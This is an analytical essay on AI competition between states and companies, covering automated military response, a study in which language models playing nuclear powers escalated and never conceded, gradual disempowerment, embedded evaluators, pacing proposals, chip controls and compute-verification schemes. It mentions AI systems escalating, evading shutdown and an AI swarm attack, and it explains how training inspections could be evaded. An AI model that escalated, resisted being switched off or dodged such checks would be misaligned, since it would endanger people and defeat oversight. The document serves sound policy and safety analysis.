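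Suppose a state has 15 minutes between the first warning of an attack and the damage, and its officers need 10 minutes to check a warning. Its rival automates its planning, which cuts the 15 minutes to 8. The officers can no longer finish their check, so the state lets software begin the response after two minutes unless somebody objects. The rival now faces a faster opponent, and its own officers lose their time to check. Both governments would prefer the original arrangement, but a state that went back to it alone would again be too slow. After a few years, either state may no longer have officers who know how to do the check. This is a form of the security dilemma, and it also has the problem Collingridge described, that the arrangement gets harder to change the longer it lasts.

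Coordination is another attraction besides speed. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a guest describes swarms that could attack from several directions at once and coordinate on a scale that people can't match. If a commander had to approve each move, the swarm would lose much of its advantage.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

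The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single case changes a rate by about 7 percentage points.

| | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
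| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, though they did not necessarily use nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

GPT-5.2's results show how a test can mislead. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent against the other models. A ministry that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

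The game also had a small chance of accidentally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change wasn't deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as choices. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned these into all-out war. A government that goes close to all-out war to frighten its rival leaves little room for a mistake by anyone.

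These results are better evidence of how models can behave than of how often a real crisis would go wrong. The study included only 21 games, and deadlines always came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. Developers have since replaced all three models he tested with newer ones. The models played assigned characters in a contest with winners and losers, which may have encouraged them to escalate, and no human players faced the same scenarios. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Defence ministries are exploring AI for advice and planning, which is far from letting it launch missiles, but an AI adviser that never suggests a concession could still narrow the options a tired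 president considers.

### Losing control without a takeover

Competitive delegation could also reach far beyond the armed forces. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described one version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist and none of them dominates. In his story, companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that rely on it most grow fastest. The companies increasingly trade with each other and make goods that people no longer understand. By the time people realise that the network is using up resources they need to survive, they depend on it too much to switch it off. Critch emphasises that replacing any one company or AI system would change little, because another would take over its role. This hypothetical story passes the one-agent test because Critch wrote it that way.

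Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments mostly serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and human oversight lose business to those that don't. People then earn and spend a smaller share, so companies have less reason to produce what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to voters, while companies can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

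People could lose influence even if their standard of living holds up. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 20 per cent while the economy tripled in size, workers would earn as much as before but control a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

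The hardest claim to establish is that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. It is plausible for two companies selling the same product, but less so for a country, which can tax AI profits, share out the income and require human judges and officials by law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Oil states are an imperfect precedent. Qatar and Kuwait don't depend on taxing their citizens' work, and they treat those citizens generously but give them limited political power. Norway also has plenty of oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic reasons for them, at least for some decades and among neighbours that trade peacefully.

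Military rivalry would make a gradual loss of control harder to prevent, because a government that slowed automation to protect its citizens' influence might fear falling behind one that didn't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that such a loss has no single agent or defining event behind it. Much of the prevention would therefore have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs.

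### Where people still have a hold

The strongest evidence that states can refuse to delegate decisions to machines comes from nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike, is generally thought to have left the last step to officers in a bunker. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Decades of intense competition haven't led governments to fully automate nuclear launch decisions, which counts against the idea that rivals always automate whatever a machine can do faster.

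But the agreement covers only the final decision, and Danzig warned in a CNAS publication that keeping "humans in the loop" is of little and declining benefit. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide. Petrov had reasons to doubt his screen, including how few missiles it showed, but an officer who gets all their information through the same AI system may have no such reason.

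Institutions can also learn from small failures. Perrow expected more nuclear disasters than the world has had, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that nuclear power and aviation are success stories despite poor knowledge of how they might fail. It projects zero public radiation deaths from Three Mile Island and about zero from Fukushima. Chernobyl, with a dangerous design and reckless operators, killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more. The article attributes these successes to several layers of protection, few facilities with competent operators, and wide agreement that the dangers call for strict control.

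AI has some of these advantages while a few companies train the best models in a few data centres, but it loses them as the models spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts AI among the harder cases, because the word covers so many different capabilities and the risks depend on what people do with them. Rules introduced after an accident can also create new problems. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading almost 1,300 times, which made it difficult to work out what some funds were worth. Markets survived, and regulators could study the records and adjust the rules, whereas two rival armies would have to learn from an incident that each wanted to keep secret.

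The supply of computing power is easier to control. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 per cent. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Because so few companies can build the hardware, a handful of governments and companies could slow the training of new frontier models if they acted together. They would have much less influence over models that people have already downloaded. The United States is also one of the competitors, so its rivals will find it hard to believe that it is restricting chips for everyone's safety.

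## Measures that change incentives, access and information

If a race gets more dangerous as more developers join, one remedy is to reduce their number. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two uninformed teams give up less safety than five, and a team with no rival gives up none. Other measures are meant to reveal what developers are doing, slow them down or limit who gets the technology, without reducing the number of developers.

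### Fewer developers

Companies could merge, or one could stand aside for another. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. No developer has publicly acted on a promise like this.

A government could also combine the best researchers and chips in one national project. Barnett and Scher compare an American project of this kind with three other futures and rate the dangers of each.

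| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internationally agreed halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **American national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light regulation, as now** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **States deter each other by sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project scores well on misuse because only one organisation would have model weights to protect. But it would not end the race with China, and might speed it up, since Beijing would face a state programme instead of several companies. It would also give a few officials control of the most powerful AI, with no competing laboratory to notice what their tests missed. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and their institute favours a halt.

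A joint project between rivals would end the competition between them, but there is little evidence that rivals would agree to one. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. It wanted to keep its bombs until the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed because they could not agree on who had to trust whom in the meantime, and rivals planning a joint AI project would have to settle the same question about their existing models.

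### Audits and embedded evaluators

Fudenberg and Koh used a model to show that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. An outside evaluator can reduce this problem by examining a company's secrets and publishing only the conclusions.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give such evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether the company kept its promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

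On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page calling for internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, and independent outside review. The companies did not set dates for carrying it out until 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance.

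Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need permission to publish.

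OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

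This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to give deeper access.

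Evaluators' lack of independence is a more basic problem. AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisor. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and already had a joint business group with it.

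Giving outside evaluators access has produced useful knowledge, such as METR's October estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. But Anthropic's competitors can also read that estimate, and may race harder because of it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting on precautions in more detail than on capability, but it is hard to show whether precautions are good enough for a model without revealing what the model can do.

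### Slowing down on purpose

Audits are the first step of Amodei's plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law prevents such agreements. The third is coordination with authoritarian states, as far as it can be verified.

Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, but that an extra year or two of safety work would now be much more valuable.

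The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" calls for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when a country develops AI above a given level of capability, and suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be best.

Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead China. Public estimates put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Unreleased American models may make the real lead longer, but it is probably still too short to allow the year or two he hopes for, so his plan depends on the third step or on holding China back.

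On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law requiring frontier developers to carry out risk assessments and accept outside tests and embedded evaluators. Regulators could also block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. This wait would directly slow the loop in which a lead in AI produces a larger lead.

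Anthropic adopted a milder version with a 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research runs continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers moved from capability work to safety and security. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

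These drawbacks are real but small. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a company improving at that rate could stop for six weeks and be back on the earlier, slower trend less than seven weeks after restarting. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to become extremely dangerous, and the waits would then add up to only 12 weeks.

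Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay either. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But it notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the delay more believable than if Anthropic had announced it only in an ordinary press release.

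Amodei also expects companies to copy good safety practices without a law requiring it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top", and the evidence for it is his own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that better safety practices don't make up for this if even the best current ones are inadequate.

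### Limits on chips and open weights

Export controls aim to limit the spread of AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to nearly the whole world. Its "diffusion rule" let 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block nearly all sales to China and Russia. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open-weight models.

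The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the earlier limits.

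Some evidence suggests that the chip export controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, and smugglers have supplied them with some of the restricted chips. Nobody knows how close China would have come without the controls. The gap between the best models is also an incomplete measure of the controls' effect, because a country with few chips may train one excellent model and still be unable to run millions of copies of it.

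The main drawback of export controls is that they give China a reason to make its own chips. Suppose controls halve China's computing power for six years, but also lead its factories to meet its needs by year six instead of year ten. If a dangerous capability appears in year three, the United States has gained valuable time. If it appears in year eight, the United States has gained no time and has lost its ability to cut off supplies. The case for controls is therefore much stronger for people who expect very powerful AI soon.

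Supporters of the H200 sales want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips so that the United States can still threaten to cut them off later. This works only if China accepts the dependence, but Beijing has pressed its companies to buy domestic chips even when American ones were available. The sales could therefore give Chinese developers more computing power now without doing much to slow the growth of China's own chip industry.

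Restrictions on publishing weights would lengthen the adaptation period more directly, because a published model spreads within hours. But a ban in one country would achieve little while developers elsewhere kept publishing models almost as good. An American ban would mostly stop American companies from offering an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The public would lose less from a shared delay, during which developers test a model and warn defenders before publishing it, and such a delay might be easier to agree on.

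### How inspectors could check a limit on training

An agreement to slow down does little good if each side suspects the other of cheating. The most developed proposals would limit the number of calculations in a training run, because large runs need chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can partly observe.

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An advanced chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but perhaps only 40 per cent of that in practice, so a run of this size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. It would take a month with 100,000 chips, or nine and a half months with 10,000.

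The first task for the parties would be to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as they once did in image recognition, a run needs only a sixteenth as much after three years. The country with 10,000 chips could then do in 18 days what used to take over nine months. Each reduction in the limit would put more ordinary computing under inspection.

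Inspectors would then count the chips. Very few factories can make advanced chips, which makes counting easier, and those factories could record each chip's serial number and buyer. The count would miss chips sold before the agreement, smuggled chips and chips from a factory that a government hid. If the world had five million chips, an error of 1 per cent would leave 50,000 unaccounted for, enough to break the limit in 58 days.

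Next they would look for undeclared data centres. Those 50,000 chips would draw roughly 75 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, and satellites can detect new power lines and cooling equipment. But a state could hide the chips among legitimate factories or split them between five sites of 15 megawatts each. Splitting them slows training because the sites have to keep exchanging results, though engineers are getting better at training across several sites.

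Inspectors would need to know what the chips at declared data centres were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 per cent of the chips were secretly breaking the rules, a sample of 50 would catch at least one 92 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were, it would do so 39 per cent of the time.

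This check fails if the owner can tamper with the chips. It is also less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, because much of that work looks to an outsider like serving customers. An inspector who examined the data closely enough to tell the two apart might learn the company's secrets, so engineers would have to build equipment that both sides trusted to reveal only a yes or no answer.

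The last resort is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, or a tip from someone who works there. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities during the 1980s without discovering its secret weapons programme, part of which was on the same site. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained broader powers to look for undeclared work. A state can still delay a visit, and a dispute over access could easily last 58 days.

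Using several checks helps. Four checks that each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret run would together expose it 94 per cent of the time if they were independent, but they aren't. A smuggled chip would be missing from both the register and the sample at declared sites, so one successful deception could defeat two checks. Verification of this kind could probably expose a large, long violation using known chips, but it would be much less reliable against a small run that used a new algorithm.

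### What two treaties made visible

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, eventually to one site each with 100 interceptors. Each country could check the other's compliance by satellite, because the large radars that such defences need take years to build. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the satellites were looking for. In 1983, American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

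The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was worth keeping because the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to answer better defences with more missiles. After the Cold War, the United States worried more about smaller states such as North Korea and wanted defences against them, so it gave six months' notice and left the treaty in 2002. The treaty ended because one party no longer wanted it, not because of cheating, and compliance was fully verifiable until then.

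The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was unusually easy to monitor because anyone can measure those chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

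The protocol also made joining attractive. Industry could develop substitutes, a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires this kind of change in the payoffs, which makes restraint the better choice for each party. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

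AI training leaves no trace in the air. Data centres, like radar sites, are large and slow to build, but satellite photographs can't show what a data centre is computing as they can show what a radar is for. Access to advanced chips could encourage countries to join an agreement, as trade did in the Montreal Protocol, if members could buy chips that others couldn't. But while a refrigerator works just as well with a different gas, a company or an army that wants the most capable AI has no equally good substitute.

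### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started with a much smaller step than a limit on training. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a separate channel for reporting serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents it covered or what each side would share.

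The channel is meant for cases like the imagined Chinese agent in an American power company's network. A prompt warning would help because a government is more believable if it reports an accident before the victim finds it than if it explains itself afterwards. But the government has to know about the accident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a reporting threshold and probably assign technical staff. Prompt warnings would depend on companies finding and reporting incidents quickly, and OpenAI took eight weeks to find the Medicare breach.

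In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release. His remarks suggest that the talks are under way, but they aren't evidence that either country has used the channel or changed how it develops AI.

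Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think narrow cooperation like this is the realistic option. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), they argue that the United States can help to contain AI incidents without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries lose if a cyberattack spreads through software they both use. This is a good argument for the channel, but it doesn't address the incentives that make incidents more likely.

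### What the critics say

Some critics think companies are protecting themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. New rules can also burden small firms. According to the legal publication Lawfare, some proposals cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but startups say they would still be affected.

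The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Audits have a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford. Amodei's September essay backed action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which would protect the companies with the best models. But a waiting period or a limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first and let others catch up, so those rules would hurt Anthropic more than a startup. A regulator that didn't depend on the companies for its information would address much of Karpf's concern.

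Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to keep AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and that society should instead become more resilient to attacks and accidents. Faster software updates and disease monitoring are useful whoever has the technology, and they don't require rivals to trust each other. But resilience mostly addresses the risks from AI's spread. Excellent computer security in a hospital, for example, doesn't protect against two governments automating their armed forces because they fear each other.

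The objection with the most political support is that slowing down would give China the lead. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government treated the other's gain as its own loss, and the third step has to overcome this difficulty.

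In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or trained engineers. American data centres also far outnumber Chinese ones by most counts. These points weaken the claim that any slowdown would be disastrous, but they apply less to hacking, which doesn't require factories.

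### Where the measures conflict

Publishing a model's weights helps defenders who had no early access, but it also ends the adaptation period. A fixed delay before publication could allow time to adapt and still give those defenders access, provided that defenders outside the large companies got help during the delay.

Secrecy causes a similar problem. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers, which slows the spread of the technology by making theft harder, but also makes it harder for a rival government to see that the company has slowed down. Embedded evaluators could confirm the slowdown, but the Chinese government has little reason to believe an American organisation that Anthropic selected.

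Liability can discourage companies from looking for accidents as well as from reporting them. In November, California sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may make developers more careful, but their lawyers may also come to see detailed records and candid conversations with evaluators as legal risks. A law could forbid extra penalties based on reports that a company makes promptly, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself.

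Reducing the number of developers makes a limit on training easier to verify, because inspectors have fewer sites and companies to monitor. But it also leaves fewer independent people who could object if a remaining developer, or the government behind it, decided to ignore the limit.

Chip controls may conflict most seriously with an international agreement. They lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But the inspections described above work best when a few known factories supply everyone. If the controls push China into making its own chips, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to count them, and China will have less to gain from letting the inspectors in.
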